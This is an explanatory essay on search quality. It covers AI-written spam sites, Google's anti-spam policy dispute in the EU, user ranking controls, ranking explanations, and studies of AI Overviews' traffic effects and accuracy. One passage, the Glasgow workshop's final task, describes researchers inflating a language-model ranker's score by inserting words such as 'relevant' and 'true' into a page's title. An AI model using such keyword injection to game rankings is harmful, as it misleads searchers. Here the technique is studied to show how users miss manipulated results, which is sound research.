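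He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025. For 44% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results came from a site that language models had mostly written. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. Such sites are probably more common than He and Govindan found, because the detector missed every test site they made with some of the newest models. They could also classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites that appeared.

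None of these studies checked whether the AI-written pages were accurate or useful, so they can't show that searchers were worse off. An expert vacuum cleaner repairer, for example, might use a language model to tidy up an excellent guide. However, He and Govindan found that only 3.1% of the AI-written sites had subscription or donation links, compared with 8.6% of the others, and that the AI-written sites more often carried adverts from Google's basic programme for websites. A site that earns its money from one-off visits can profit by looking good on the results page, even if its visitors leave dissatisfied.

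### What Google's own score can show

In a brief filed after the monopoly trial, Google told the court that its search quality had "continuously improved" over 25 years. It also said that it sets yearly goals for improvement using its information satisfaction score, which combines raters' grades. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024) reproduces these passages, which contain no yearly scores.

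This evidence deserves some weight because Google can grade far more queries than any academic, covering all the kinds of search people make, and can compare two rankings on the same queries on the same day. If raters prefer the new ranking across thousands of such comparisons, the change probably helped.

But gains of this kind don't guarantee that search gets better over time. Suppose the score starts the year at 70. Engineers launch changes that together raise it by 2 points in tests, while new spam and the closure of good sites lower it by 3. The score would end the year at 69, higher than the 67 it would have reached without the launches. Google's engineers could correctly say that their changes helped even though results got worse, as critics claim. To detect the fall, Google would have to grade fresh results every year with the same instructions and a comparable set of queries. Even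 then, the score would not reflect any change in what people expect.

Imitations of quality that rank well can also deceive raters. Google asks raters to consider whether a page's creator has experience and expertise. He and Govindan found 18 AI-written sites, with more than 290,000 posts in total, that shared one advertising account. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author, with a generated portrait and a short biography. Careful raters may catch this, but others will give the page a better grade because of the invented author. Because Google uses raters' grades to train and tune its ranking, the ranking is optimized for those grades, which may rise faster than the quality they are meant to measure.

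Google has acknowledged at least one period of poor search results. In a November 2025 statement, *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, it said that several years earlier it had "heard loud and clear from users" about degraded and spammy results, and that this was the reason for its policy on rented pages.

### The dispute over rented pages

Publishers object to the policy. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) argues that sponsored pages and affiliate reviews pay for journalism, and that Google is penalising struggling newspapers for ordinary commercial deals. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies may treat businesses that depend on them. The Commission said the policy seemed to affect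 "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google replied that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

Google partly relaxed the policy in August 2026, when it faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Since 30 August, manual demotions under the policy have not applied to searches made in the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. Google may instead separate the rented section from the rest of the site, so that the section gradually ranks on its own merits. A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy, which unfairly penalised publishers", as The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports. The policy still applies in full elsewhere.

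If a newspaper rents space to a payday lender, demoting the lender's pages protects searchers but costs the newspaper money it may spend on reporting. A regulator who considers only the newspaper's interests will miss the harm the lender's pages do to searchers. But under the policy, demotion depended on why a page was on the site rather than how useful it was. If an outside laboratory published careful noise tests in a rented section, a demotion could hide the tests the cat owner was looking for.

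Separating a section from its host site seems fairer to both sides than demoting it. PPC Land compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy, whereas a demotion is a penalty. The lender's pages no longer benefit from the newspaper's reputation, and the laboratory's tests can still rank on their merits. The drawback is that Google presumes pages resemble their site partly because it can't judge every new page directly, and it has promised only that separated sections will rank independently "over time". Until then, European searchers may see more rented pages near the top of their results.

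Protecting some publishers can also be unfair to others. PPC Land reports that Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, complained that the Commission was defending the income large publishers make from spam while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that Google's ranking changes had wiped out. A little-known reviewer who tests vacuum cleaners at home has to compete with companies that can rent a famous publisher's name.

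The split makes a useful test possible, because the same page can now be demoted in London but not in Dublin. People in both cities could make the same searches and say whether they found what they wanted. Comparing their answers would help show whether the demotions had been protecting people.

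## Do people use ranking controls, and do the controls help?

A searcher who disagrees with Google about rented pages could rank them lower herself if her search engine let her. Google has offered controls like this twice and withdrawn them both times. Few people may have wanted them, or they may have been too much trouble to use. Even people who use a control may not get better results, so evidence about how many people use it has to be kept separate from evidence about whether it helps.

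### SearchWiki and blocked sites

In November 2008 Google launched SearchWiki, which let people move, delete, add and comment on results. Battelle (2008), in *Google SearchWiki*, quotes the announcement's example of a keen hiker whose favourite trail map site always ranked fourth or fifth. The hiker could now move it to the top, and the change would affect only their own searches. Battelle wondered whether many searchers had ever wanted to do this.

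Some users quickly asked for a way to turn SearchWiki off because it cluttered the results page. Search Engine Land's *Google SearchWiki* reports that its product manager, Cedric Dupont, refused, saying that people who turned it off would "never get used to the new offering". Within weeks, Marissa Mayer of Google promised an off switch, according to Search Engine Land's *Google SearchWiki To Get Off Button, Might Get Used As Ranking Signal*. SearchWiki also created a privacy problem. Google showed voters' nicknames next to the results they had voted for, so a stranger could learn what they had searched for. Joho the Blog's *Google SeachWiki’s surprising missteps* describes its author changing his nickname to something harder to identify.

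Google replaced SearchWiki in March 2010 with stars, which people could click to mark a page they wanted to find again. Dupont and Watson (2010), in *Stars make search more personal*, explained that people in Google's tests had liked marking pages but not changing the order of the results. Boulton (2010), in *Google Cans SearchWiki for Starred Search Results*, agreed that few people had used SearchWiki but blamed its design. He found it tedious, and the link for adding a result was at the bottom of the page, where people rarely look.

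Google's next control let people block sites. It was part of Google's response to critics who were saying in early 2011 that its results had become less relevant. In February, Cutts (2011) announced a blocking extension for Chrome and invited "tech-savvy" users to try it. In March Google added blocking to the results page. When someone opened a result and came back, a link appeared beside it that let them hide everything from that site in future. Google then removed the star button from the results page, according to Search Engine Land's *You Can Hate (Block) But No Longer Love (Star) Google’s Search Results*.

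The blocking link disappeared in January 2012, when Google launched a more heavily personalised version of its results. Google said at first that it was restoring the link, but a year later it had no firm plans to do so, according to Search Engine Land's *A Year Later, Google’s Block Sites Feature Remains Blocked*. In March 2013, Google announced that it had permanently discontinued the feature, without giving a reason. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discontinues Blocked Sites After Months Of It Not Working* raises the possibility that too few people had used it.

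Blocking also helped Google while the feature lasted. According to Search Engine Watch (2013), Google said it used the blocked sites as a signal in Panda, a ranking update that was part of its response to the same complaints. One person's block could therefore slightly lower a site's ranking for everyone, including the great majority who never blocked anything.

### How many people use controls now

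Lewandowski gives no figure for how rarely ordinary searchers use advanced search. Google has published several figures for Preferred Sources, the feature that lets people choose news outlets they want to see more often, and Rijo collected them.

| Date | Different sites that somebody had chosen |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | nearly 90,000 |
| 27 May 2026 | more than 345,000 |
| 20 August 2026 | more than 600,000 |

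About 255,000 sites joined the list in the 24 weeks to late May, and another 255,000 joined in the next 12 weeks. The pace doubled when Google extended the feature to its AI answers, though the extension may not have caused the increase.

These figures are counts of sites, so they don't show how many people use the feature. A newspaper chosen by a million people adds one to the total, as does a blog chosen only by its author. If each user picked four sites that nobody else picked, 150,000 users would be enough to reach 600,000. The true number of users is surely higher, because many people choose the same well-known outlets, but the total is consistent with almost any level of use. Keverenge reports that Google said in December 2026 that use of the feature had grown more than sevenfold during the year, but the number of users can't be worked out from that without a starting number.

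In October, Google began emailing some site owners how many people had selected their site. Rijo (2026), in *Google emails site owners how many people chose them*, describes one of these emails, which gave a count of 4,345 selections. This count covers only one site, so it can't represent the 600,000 others.

Google also says that people click on a site twice as often, on average, once they have chosen it. The increase could come from the feature showing chosen sites more often. If an outlet appears twice as often in the news box and a reader clicks on the same fraction of its links, her clicks double even if she likes the articles no more than before. People may also choose a site just as they are becoming regular readers of it. Google hasn't disclosed what it compares the clicks with, and Digiday's *Without transparency, publishers can’t tell if Google’s Preferred Sources feature benefits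 them* reports that publishers can't measure the effect themselves.

People who pay for a search engine with ranking controls have shown more commitment, but there are few of them. Kagi's *Changelog* reported 50,000 customers in June 2025, and by November 2026 Kagi was advertising more than 75,000 paying members, still a tiny number compared with Google's audience. Kagi also has no adverts, so some members may pay for that and never adjust a site's rank. Google's free blocking extension had over 176,000 users in early 2013.

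### Unwanted, or too much work?

Google's tests of SearchWiki are the most direct evidence that people do not want to change rankings, but Google published no numbers from them. SearchWiki was also unusually laborious, because people had to move results one at a time for a single query. Someone who finds that annoying might still be happy to ask for recent pages.

SearchWiki was also visible enough that people complained they couldn't get rid of it. A better explanation is that it gave them too little in return for their effort. Suppose that moving a result takes 15 seconds and saves 3 seconds each time the person repeats the query. She has to repeat it five times to recover the time, so the control does little for one-off searches like the cat owner's. Blocking a site might take 5 seconds and save one second each time the site would have appeared. It would also take five appearances to recover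 the time, but a large general retailer could appear five times in an afternoon.

If this reasoning is right, controls that apply to every query should be more popular. The blocking extension is consistent with this, since it had 176,000 users even though it worked only in Chrome and did not sync blocks between computers.

Blocking a site helps less when the results a person dislikes are spread over more sites. If ten sites produce half of those results, ten blocks remove half of them. If 10,000 sites each produce an equal share, ten blocks remove a thousandth. In *Die Aboverlängerung für Kagi steht an*, Kagi subscriber alexolma (2026) writes that sorting out results by hand was once a decisive reason to choose Kagi but is now too much work because the web has so much "slop". The subscriber also searches less, down from 600 times a month to about ten times a day, partly because AI subscriptions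 have taken over some of the work. This is a single blog post, but other people who block sites one by one probably face the same problem.

Most searchers seem to have a weak interest in controlling the ranking, and a little work is enough to put them off, though a minority cares more. This makes it hard to tell whether low use comes from lack of interest or inconvenience, because a person who won't use a control that takes 15 seconds may still use it if it takes two. Google could test this by giving randomly chosen groups more and less convenient versions of the same control. If hardly anyone used even the easiest version, lack of interest would be the better explanation.

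A ranking control can help the people who use it even if they are few. If 2% of searchers block sites and each saves a minute a day, the other 98% lose nothing as long as the control doesn't get in their way. SearchWiki initially did get in their way because it cluttered everyone's results page.

### Explaining why a result ranks where it does

Someone who wants to change a ranking has to know what is wrong with it, so advocates of control usually want engines to explain their results too. In *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust*, Ramos and Eickhoff (2020) tested a simple kind of explanation on people recruited online.

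Their search engine ranked pages with BM25, an old and widely used formula that gives each word in the query a score and adds the scores up. For a page of average length, a word contributes

rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k)

where rarity is higher for words that few pages contain, f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, and k limits the reward for repetition. With k at 1.2, one mention earns the rarity value itself, three mentions earn 1.57 times as much, and ten mentions earn 1.96 times as much. Long pages get a lower score for the same number of mentions.

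Ramos and Eickhoff put a bar beside each result, divided into coloured pieces, one for each word in the query. If the cat owner searched for "quiet vacuum cat", she could see that a page had come first because of "vacuum" and "cat", and that "quiet" had added nothing to its ranking. She could then skip the page or rephrase her query.

The experiment had three versions of the results page, each with 50 participants. One showed only titles, another added a 50-word abstract for each result, and the third added the bars as well. Participants had to search a collection of aerospace articles to find out what structural problems affect high-speed aircraft, and then pass a multiple-choice quiz. If they failed, they could search again.

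| | Titles | Titles and abstracts | Titles, abstracts and bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with favourable statements (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.09 | 3.79 |
| Frustration | 9.30 | 10.42 | 7.42 |
| Time on the task | 85.9 s | 70.7 s | 67.6 s |

People liked the version with bars best and found it the least frustrating. They also finished sooner, but most of the time saved came from the abstracts, which ordinary search engines already show. The abstracts cut 15.2 seconds and the bars another 3.1, or about 4%.

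The three groups did equally well on the quiz. This comparison may miss a real difference, because Ramos and Eickhoff left out anyone who failed four times. If one version had caused more people to fail that often, the scores would not show it. The participants also spent little more than a minute on the task, so the results may not apply to someone who spends an hour comparing vacuum cleaners.

More worryingly, people who saw the bars agreed more strongly that the order of the results matched their trustworthiness than people who saw only titles and abstracts. BM25 counts words and doesn't measure trustworthiness, so a fraudulent page that mentions the right words can get a long bar. The bars explained the ranking accurately, but they still seem to have led some people to believe, without good reason, that it reflected trustworthiness.

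The bars explained the ranking but did not let anyone change it. The small experiments on actual controls had conflicting results. Written requests made film enthusiasts more satisfied in the study by Carroll and colleagues, but editing weighted words gave students worse recommendations in the study by Ahn and colleagues. The two studies differed in too many ways to show why their results conflicted.

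### The Glasgow workshops

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops that researchers in Glasgow held in November and December 2025, in which 21 people examined search rankings and tried some controls. The workshops had four, nine and eight participants, and each lasted two and a half hours. The researchers recruited on the university's campus and paid each participant £40. Most participants were between 25 and 34, and many were postgraduates, but the group also included a retired teacher and an analytics manager.

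Before using the search engine, participants wrote down what mattered to them in a ranking. Relevance came up most often (22 times), followed by freedom from bias (15), accuracy (12) and user control (9). They used relevance to mean more than matching a topic. One wanted scientific articles for medical searches, and others linked relevance to evidence and trustworthiness. They also wanted rankings free of commercial influence, and one asked for the "ability to customise and understand the 'ranking' parameters".

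They then searched a copy of the English Wikipedia for "famous doctor" with two ranking systems. BM25 did badly because it looked for the two words separately and returned pages that merely contained them. MonoT5, a language model, reordered BM25's top 100 pages by meaning and returned mostly biographies. By the researchers' grades, BM25 scored 0.09 on NDCG and MonoT5 a perfect 1.00.

Participants preferred MonoT5's results but still found fault with them. The doctors in the results were nearly all men, mostly European and apparently all dead. One participant wanted to know how the system measured fame. A rater who checked only whether each page was about a famous doctor would have missed these concerns, and the perfect score didn't reflect them.

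Next came a version with controls. Participants could:

- switch between the two ranking systems, labelled "Generic Keyword Search" and "AI-Powered Ranking";
- see which country a page and its sources came from, how many views it had, and in which languages it existed;
- filter the results by these properties;
- turn on an "auto-fairness" setting, which evened out the representation of different groups of pages.

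The extra information helped people notice patterns of bias, but many thought the controls came too late in the process. One person compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The complaint has a technical basis, because MonoT5 and the filters could only work with the 100 pages BM25 had retrieved. Rezk and colleagues cite a finding by Jaenich and colleagues that re-ranking is unlikely to fully correct a bias from the first stage.

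Workshop participants wanted to know where the pages came from and how the system ordered them. They also wanted to act on problems they found, for example by reporting a harmful result, and they were frustrated when shown faults they couldn't fix. But most people who ask for a control in a workshop may never use it at home, and the workshops did not measure whether the controls helped anyone find better pages.

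For the last task, Rezk and colleagues tampered with the results. Participants searched for "Tylenol", an American brand of painkiller, and saw MonoT5's top five pages. One was a biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th, with the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" added to its title and extract. MonoT5 scores each page together with a short prompt, and words like these can inflate the score.

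The researchers had shown only five results to make the odd one easier to spot, and had asked people to read the extracts carefully. Participants still accepted the list, and one wrote that the results seemed "quite relevant". They became suspicious of the biography only after the organisers prompted them several times to look at individual results. Once they knew about the trick, several said they had expected too much of the system, including one who wrote, "I thought AI would be wiser."

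Rezk and colleagues conclude that MonoT5's earlier success had made people less critical. When BM25 returned poor results, participants saw an obvious failure by a crude machine. MonoT5 had seemed to understand them, so they assumed it had a reason for ranking the biography so high. The label "AI-Powered Ranking", which participants had just seen, may have encouraged this.

This explanation is plausible, but the workshops could not test it properly because everyone did the tasks in the same order. People might have overlooked the biography even if they had never seen MonoT5 before. Nobody needed information about Tylenol, and the page wasn't an absurd result, since it listed brands that Keaney had advertised, apparently including Tylenol. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers could show the altered results to some groups before MonoT5 had impressed them and to others afterwards.

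The altered search also had none of the controls from the earlier task, so the workshops don't show whether those controls would have exposed the trick. Some explanations might have made the trick more convincing. A bar like those Ramos and Eickhoff used would probably have shown a large contribution from the word "Tylenol", which could have made the biography look like a particularly good match.

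The result matters for user control because people can correct only the faults they notice. The cat owner can block a site for its pop-ups, but someone else would have to detect a fake review that seems to answer her question.

### Avoiding views one dislikes

The opposite worry is that people will use controls too effectively and remove whatever they disagree with. For this reason, Lewandowski questioned whether people should choose news sources by their politics. Battelle was concerned about what people have in common. He compared Google in 2008 to the morning newspaper of earlier times, a kind of "social glue", because everyone got much the same results.

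Robertson and colleagues' study of Google searches in the US gives some reason to expect this kind of avoidance. It found that people visited more partisan news than Google had shown them. If they chose their own sources, they might well make their results resemble the news they already read. A feature for choosing favourites makes that easy, since people naturally pick outlets they know.

The little evidence available on how people use ranking controls suggests that they want to avoid clutter and dead ends, and are not acting for political reasons. On Kagi's public list of the sites its members block most, versions of Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures, took the top seven places. Kagi also quotes members who say they block Facebook, Quora, Amazon and pages behind a paywall.

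But a list of the most blocked sites could hide a lot of political blocking. If 30% of members blocked Pinterest and another 40% each blocked one news site for political reasons, spread evenly over 20 outlets, each outlet would be blocked by only 2% of members. No outlet would come near the top of the list, even though more members blocked a site for political reasons than blocked Pinterest. Kagi chose the quotations for a page that promotes the feature, and people who pay for a search engine are unlikely to be typical.

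Google's figures are also inconclusive. *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search* (Osborn, 2025) reports that over half of the users in early tests of Preferred Sources chose four or more outlets, but four outlets can all take the same political line. The design offers better protection against one-sided results, because a chosen outlet gets a boost only when it has something fresh and relevant to the search, and other sites still appear. This leaves more room for opposing views than a control that removes outlets the user disagrees with.

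Defenders of user control can also reply that an engine without controls makes the same kind of choice for people. Google's *6 ways to get a more customized Search experience* explains that when personalisation is on, Google promotes relevant sites a person often revisits. Somebody who reads only conservative newspapers may see more of them without asking. If she had chosen them from a list, she would at least know why they kept appearing and could remove them.

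The Glasgow participants worried about default rankings too. Some thought that rankings favoured Western and English-speaking culture, and one said that the two or three companies that control most AI tools could use them for "their own bias". These participants didn't see a standard ranking as a neutral alternative to user control.

This reply shows that somebody always chooses, but some choices may still be better than others. A control that followed people's tastes could have served the participants in the study by Robertson and colleagues worse than Google's default did. An experiment could give a randomly chosen group a control over news sources and compare what it read over several months with what everyone else read. The researchers would also need to ask people whether they were glad of the difference, because blocking a dishonest website and blocking an honest opponent would both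 narrow the range of news they saw.

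## Do AI-written answers serve searchers' goals better?

With Google's old ranking controls, people had to move results or block sites one at a time, which was more work than most of them would do. A search engine that answers in sentences takes much less work to adjust. The cat owner could type, "Which vacuum cleaner under $150 is quiet enough for thin walls and copes with long cat hair? Only use tests by people who don't sell them." If the answer recommends a machine that is too loud, she can say so and get another recommendation.

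Google's AI Mode lets people search by chatting. In *Introducing AI Mode in the UK*, Budaraju (2025) gives the example of someone who wants things to do in Edinburgh with friends who love food, music and "exploring off the beaten track". She reports that early users' questions were two or three times as long as ordinary queries. If an ordinary query has about three words, these questions had at most about nine, so many people probably still leave out much of what they want. But a person who gets a poor answer can now add a condition in plain words, even if nobody has designed a control for it.

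### How an AI answer is made

Google has two main kinds of AI answer. AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page, usually above the links, when Google's systems predict that one will add something to the results. AI Mode replaces the list of links with a conversation. For both, a model may first turn one question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google lists "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" among the possible searches. The cat owner's question might become separate searches for noise tests, machines that handle cat hair, and models under $150.

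The engine then retrieves and ranks pages for each search, and a language model draws on some of them to write an answer with links. Such systems often rank paragraphs instead of whole pages (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *NExT-Search*). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports that, according to a Google engineer, AI Overviews use the "old style" of retrieval and ranking with the AI on top, while AI Mode has its own newer platform that still runs on search.

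Fan-out can find pages that a single search would miss. In the earlier example, where 2% of matching pages were independent tests, a search that fetched 40 pages had a 45% chance of finding none. Five searches that each fetched 40 different pages would reduce that chance to 0.98^200, or about 2%. A search aimed at noise tests would probably do even better.

Ranking still decides which of those pages reach the reader. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that AI Overviews cite a median of eight pages. The cat owner can scroll down a page of links to a result that the engine ranked too low, but if the model leaves a test out of its answer, she may never learn that the test exists. The model can also make mistakes when it splits a request into searches. If it leaves out the detail about thin walls, none of its searches will look for quiet machines, and the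 answer may still seem complete.

Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google chooses sources for its answers differently from how it ranks links. Fan-out, in which Google runs several related searches to build an answer, might explain much of the difference, since a search such as "remove weeds without chemicals" returns different pages from the user's original question. Either way, a person can't tell from the ranked results below an answer which pages were used to write it.

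The links in the answer are also an imperfect guide to its sources. According to *AI features and your website*, Google's models look for more supporting pages while writing the response. A link beside a sentence may therefore lead to a page that supports the sentence rather than the page it came from.

### Fewer clicks, much the same satisfaction

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to pages with one.

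People also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to results pages with an overview, compared with 16% for other results pages. Pew counted a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, so some of them may only have glanced at another program. Pew collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have changed. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for query length and form, but they could not rule out that Google shows overviews for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

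Agarwal and Sen (2026) address that problem with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and closed the gap it left. For the third, the extension sent all searches to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups did not notice a change or were unsure. The table covers the searches for which Google produced an overview, about 42% of the total.

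| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on adverts per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the fall. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page.

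After two weeks, people in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at about 4 out of 5. Google (2025), by contrast, had said that people who use AI Overviews are happier with their results, and that the overviews had increased use of Google by over 10% for the kinds of query that show them. Budaraju wrote that clicks from these pages were "higher quality" because people were more likely to spend longer on the sites they visited. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people spent on those sites or how often they quickly returned.

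The experiment is weaker evidence against Google's claim about increased use, because it could not reliably detect an increase of the size Google described. A 10% rise in searches that show an overview would mean about four extra searches per person in two weeks. People with overviews made five more searches on average than people without them, but the margin of error was about 17 searches either way.

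Agarwal and Sen conclude that the overviews take visitors from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. But people who are equally satisfied after fewer clicks may have saved effort, which a five-point rating would probably not measure. The ratings also don't measure whether people learned what they needed.

People in the AI Mode group were clearly less satisfied, with ratings of about 3. More of them dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. This is a reason not to force conversational search on everyone, but it is a weak test of whether AI-written answers can serve searchers better. The extension sent every search to AI Mode, even when someone only wanted to reach the Walmart website. Someone who chooses AI Mode for a long question about vacuum cleaners may well find it better than a list of links.

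Studies of other sites and services also find that answers send few visitors onwards. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions and, according to Xu and colleagues, estimated that AI Overviews reduced traffic by about 15%. Shi, Gu and Zhu's *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found visits to other sites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries on American desktop computers. The comparison is rough because many people use ChatGPT for tasks, such as writing, that need no website. Sites that depend on advertising got a smaller share of the visitors sent by ChatGPT than of those sent by Google, while reference and technical sites got a larger share. If fewer people visit the site of the reviewer who measures vacuum cleaner noise, she may stop measuring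 it, and later answers will have less to draw on.

### Accuracy and sources

Xu and colleagues tested whether the pages cited in AI Overviews support what the overviews say. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending queries through Google and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

| Result of the check | Share of claims |
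|---|---|
| Supported clearly | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Missing from the cited pages | 7.0% |

For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon", but according to the cited pages, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The model's checks seem reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

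Altogether, 11% of claims lacked proper support. An average overview contained about 13 claims, so if unsupported claims were spread at random, 78% of overviews (1 − 0.89^13) would include at least one. They probably cluster, which would make the share lower. The researchers did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, so some claims in the last row may have come from those pages. Unsupported claims can also be true, and a claim that matches its cited page can be false if the page is wrong.

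The sites cited in the overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad classes, had found the opposite. The newer measure is finer, but it covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the pages in the ordinary results. More credible sources did not make the overviews more accurate, because the credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully an overview represented them.

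Half of the queries in this study were about sport. Only 158 were about shopping, and just 23 of those produced an overview, so the study is poor evidence about searches for products such as vacuum cleaners. Answers on other subjects may be worse. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues in which overviews appeared for 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

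### Where the news comes from

An accurate answer can still draw on a narrow range of sources. In *Web search in Latin America* (November 2026), Kerche, Hafner and colleagues compared the news sources that search engines and language models use. They took 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine countries, from Brazil to Haiti, and had a model write a question about each. They put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four models that could search the web (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar).

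The researchers sent each question in up to four versions, varying the language (English or the country's main language) and the location (that country or the United States) to imitate a local, a tourist, an emigrant and a foreigner. They made 49,207 requests in all and kept the first ten results from each search engine.

To measure variety, they calculated how often different responses relied on the same outlets. Take two responses at random, then one news outlet at random from each. If C is the chance that both are the same outlet, then

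effective number of outlets = 1 / C

A chance of 1% gives 100 effective outlets. A system that names many outlets but names a few of them most of the time gets a low score.

For questions in English about a single country, all four models drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines did. In local languages, GPT-4o mini and Sonar used fewer, but Grok used more. Part of the gap in English arose because search engines already serve English speakers better. Across all nine countries, Google gave foreigners 124 effective outlets and locals 76.5.

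The models also used less domestic news than the search engines did when a local person asked in the local language. On average, 41.3% of the news outlets in the search engines' results were domestic. The models' shares were lower by 3.6 (GPT-4o mini) to 11.6 (Sonar) percentage points. GPT-4o mini's share was not significantly lower than that of Google, which returned the least domestic news of the three engines.

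The results may not hold for current products, because these models were small or old by late 2026 and the researchers reached them through programming interfaces rather than the apps most people use. The researchers also counted only the sources that GPT-4o mini cited, but counted every page they could see that the other systems retrieved. They did not ask real users which outlets they wanted. A Peruvian might prefer a foreign newspaper on a subject that the local press avoids. A user who wants Peruvian sources could also ask for them, but none of the study's questions did.

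A different experiment suggests that AI answers don't always narrow what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a late 2024 trial in which *The Washington Post* showed some of its 37,561 participants an AI answer above the results of its own site search. Among those readers, collective attention became more diverse, and they had more of their reading in common. Both groups searched only the *Post*'s articles, so the trial can't show how an AI system would select among newspapers.

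### When the clicks stop

A search engine that answers questions itself also loses evidence about which pages are good. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people with AI Overviews clicked on outside websites 0.52 times per search, about 19% less than the 0.64 for people without them. Google still gets an enormous number of clicks, but the missing ones are not a random sample. When an overview was at the top, clicks on the first organic result fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. The engine therefore collects the least evidence about the questions it answers itself and the pages it ranked highest for them.

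According to Dai and colleagues, AI answers also give search engines less specific feedback. Clicks and skips provide information about particular pages, but a thumbs down on an AI answer shows only that something went wrong. The model may have split the question badly, the search may have missed the best page, or the model may have misinterpreted a good one.

Their example is a request to plan a trip to SIGIR 2025, an academic conference. The system searches for flights before finding out when and where the conference takes place. It searches for sightseeing, which the user doesn't care about, and leaves out the registration fee. It also retrieves a page about the 2023 conference. The final answer gives the wrong venue and the wrong dates, 15–19 July instead of 13–17 July. A thumbs down would not identify any of these faults.

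As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose NExT-Search, which would let people correct each stage. In "User Debug Mode", the conference-goer could delete the sightseeing search, add one for the fee, limit the sources to the official website and mark the dates that are wrong. The system would redo every later step after each correction. It would also keep the original versions as examples of what to avoid and the corrected ones as examples of what to do, so that it could learn from them as search engines learn from clicks.

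Most people won't take that much trouble. For them, in a "Shadow User Mode", a program would suggest corrections based on their past behaviour, and they would only have to confirm them. A "feedback store" would let people sell their corrected searches as templates to others with similar needs.

Dai and colleagues offer this as a vision and haven't tested it. The history of SearchWiki gives reason to doubt that many people would debug their searches, but an engine as large as Google might not need many. Google says it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so if people corrected one in 10,000, it would receive over a million corrected searches a day. But these corrections would come from unusually keen users, whose wishes may differ from everyone else's.

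A deeper weakness of the shadow mode is that users may approve its suggestions without much thought. The engine would then learn from a program's guesses about what they want, and a wrong guess could reinforce itself. The store would also attract people with something to sell. For example, a vacuum cleaner manufacturer could offer a free buying template that favours the company's own tests.

Conversations provide some new evidence without any of this machinery. If the cat owner replies, "Quieter than that", she tells the engine what was wrong more exactly than a click could. If she leaves without replying, there is again no way to tell whether she was satisfied or gave up. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes one way to study such cases. A browser plugin recorded what people did on a search engine with AI overviews, and a small questionnaire under each overview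 invited them to rate it from one to five and give reasons. With enough of these ratings, researchers can check which behaviours accompany a good answer.

### Adverts inside the answer

Critics of advertising feared that a search engine gains from results that leave people ready to click on an advert. AI answers could weaken that incentive if people paid for them by subscription, or strengthen it if the engine sold places in them. Google extended adverts in AI Overviews from the United States to 11 more countries in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare*. Xu and colleagues found that adverts sometimes appear above the overview.

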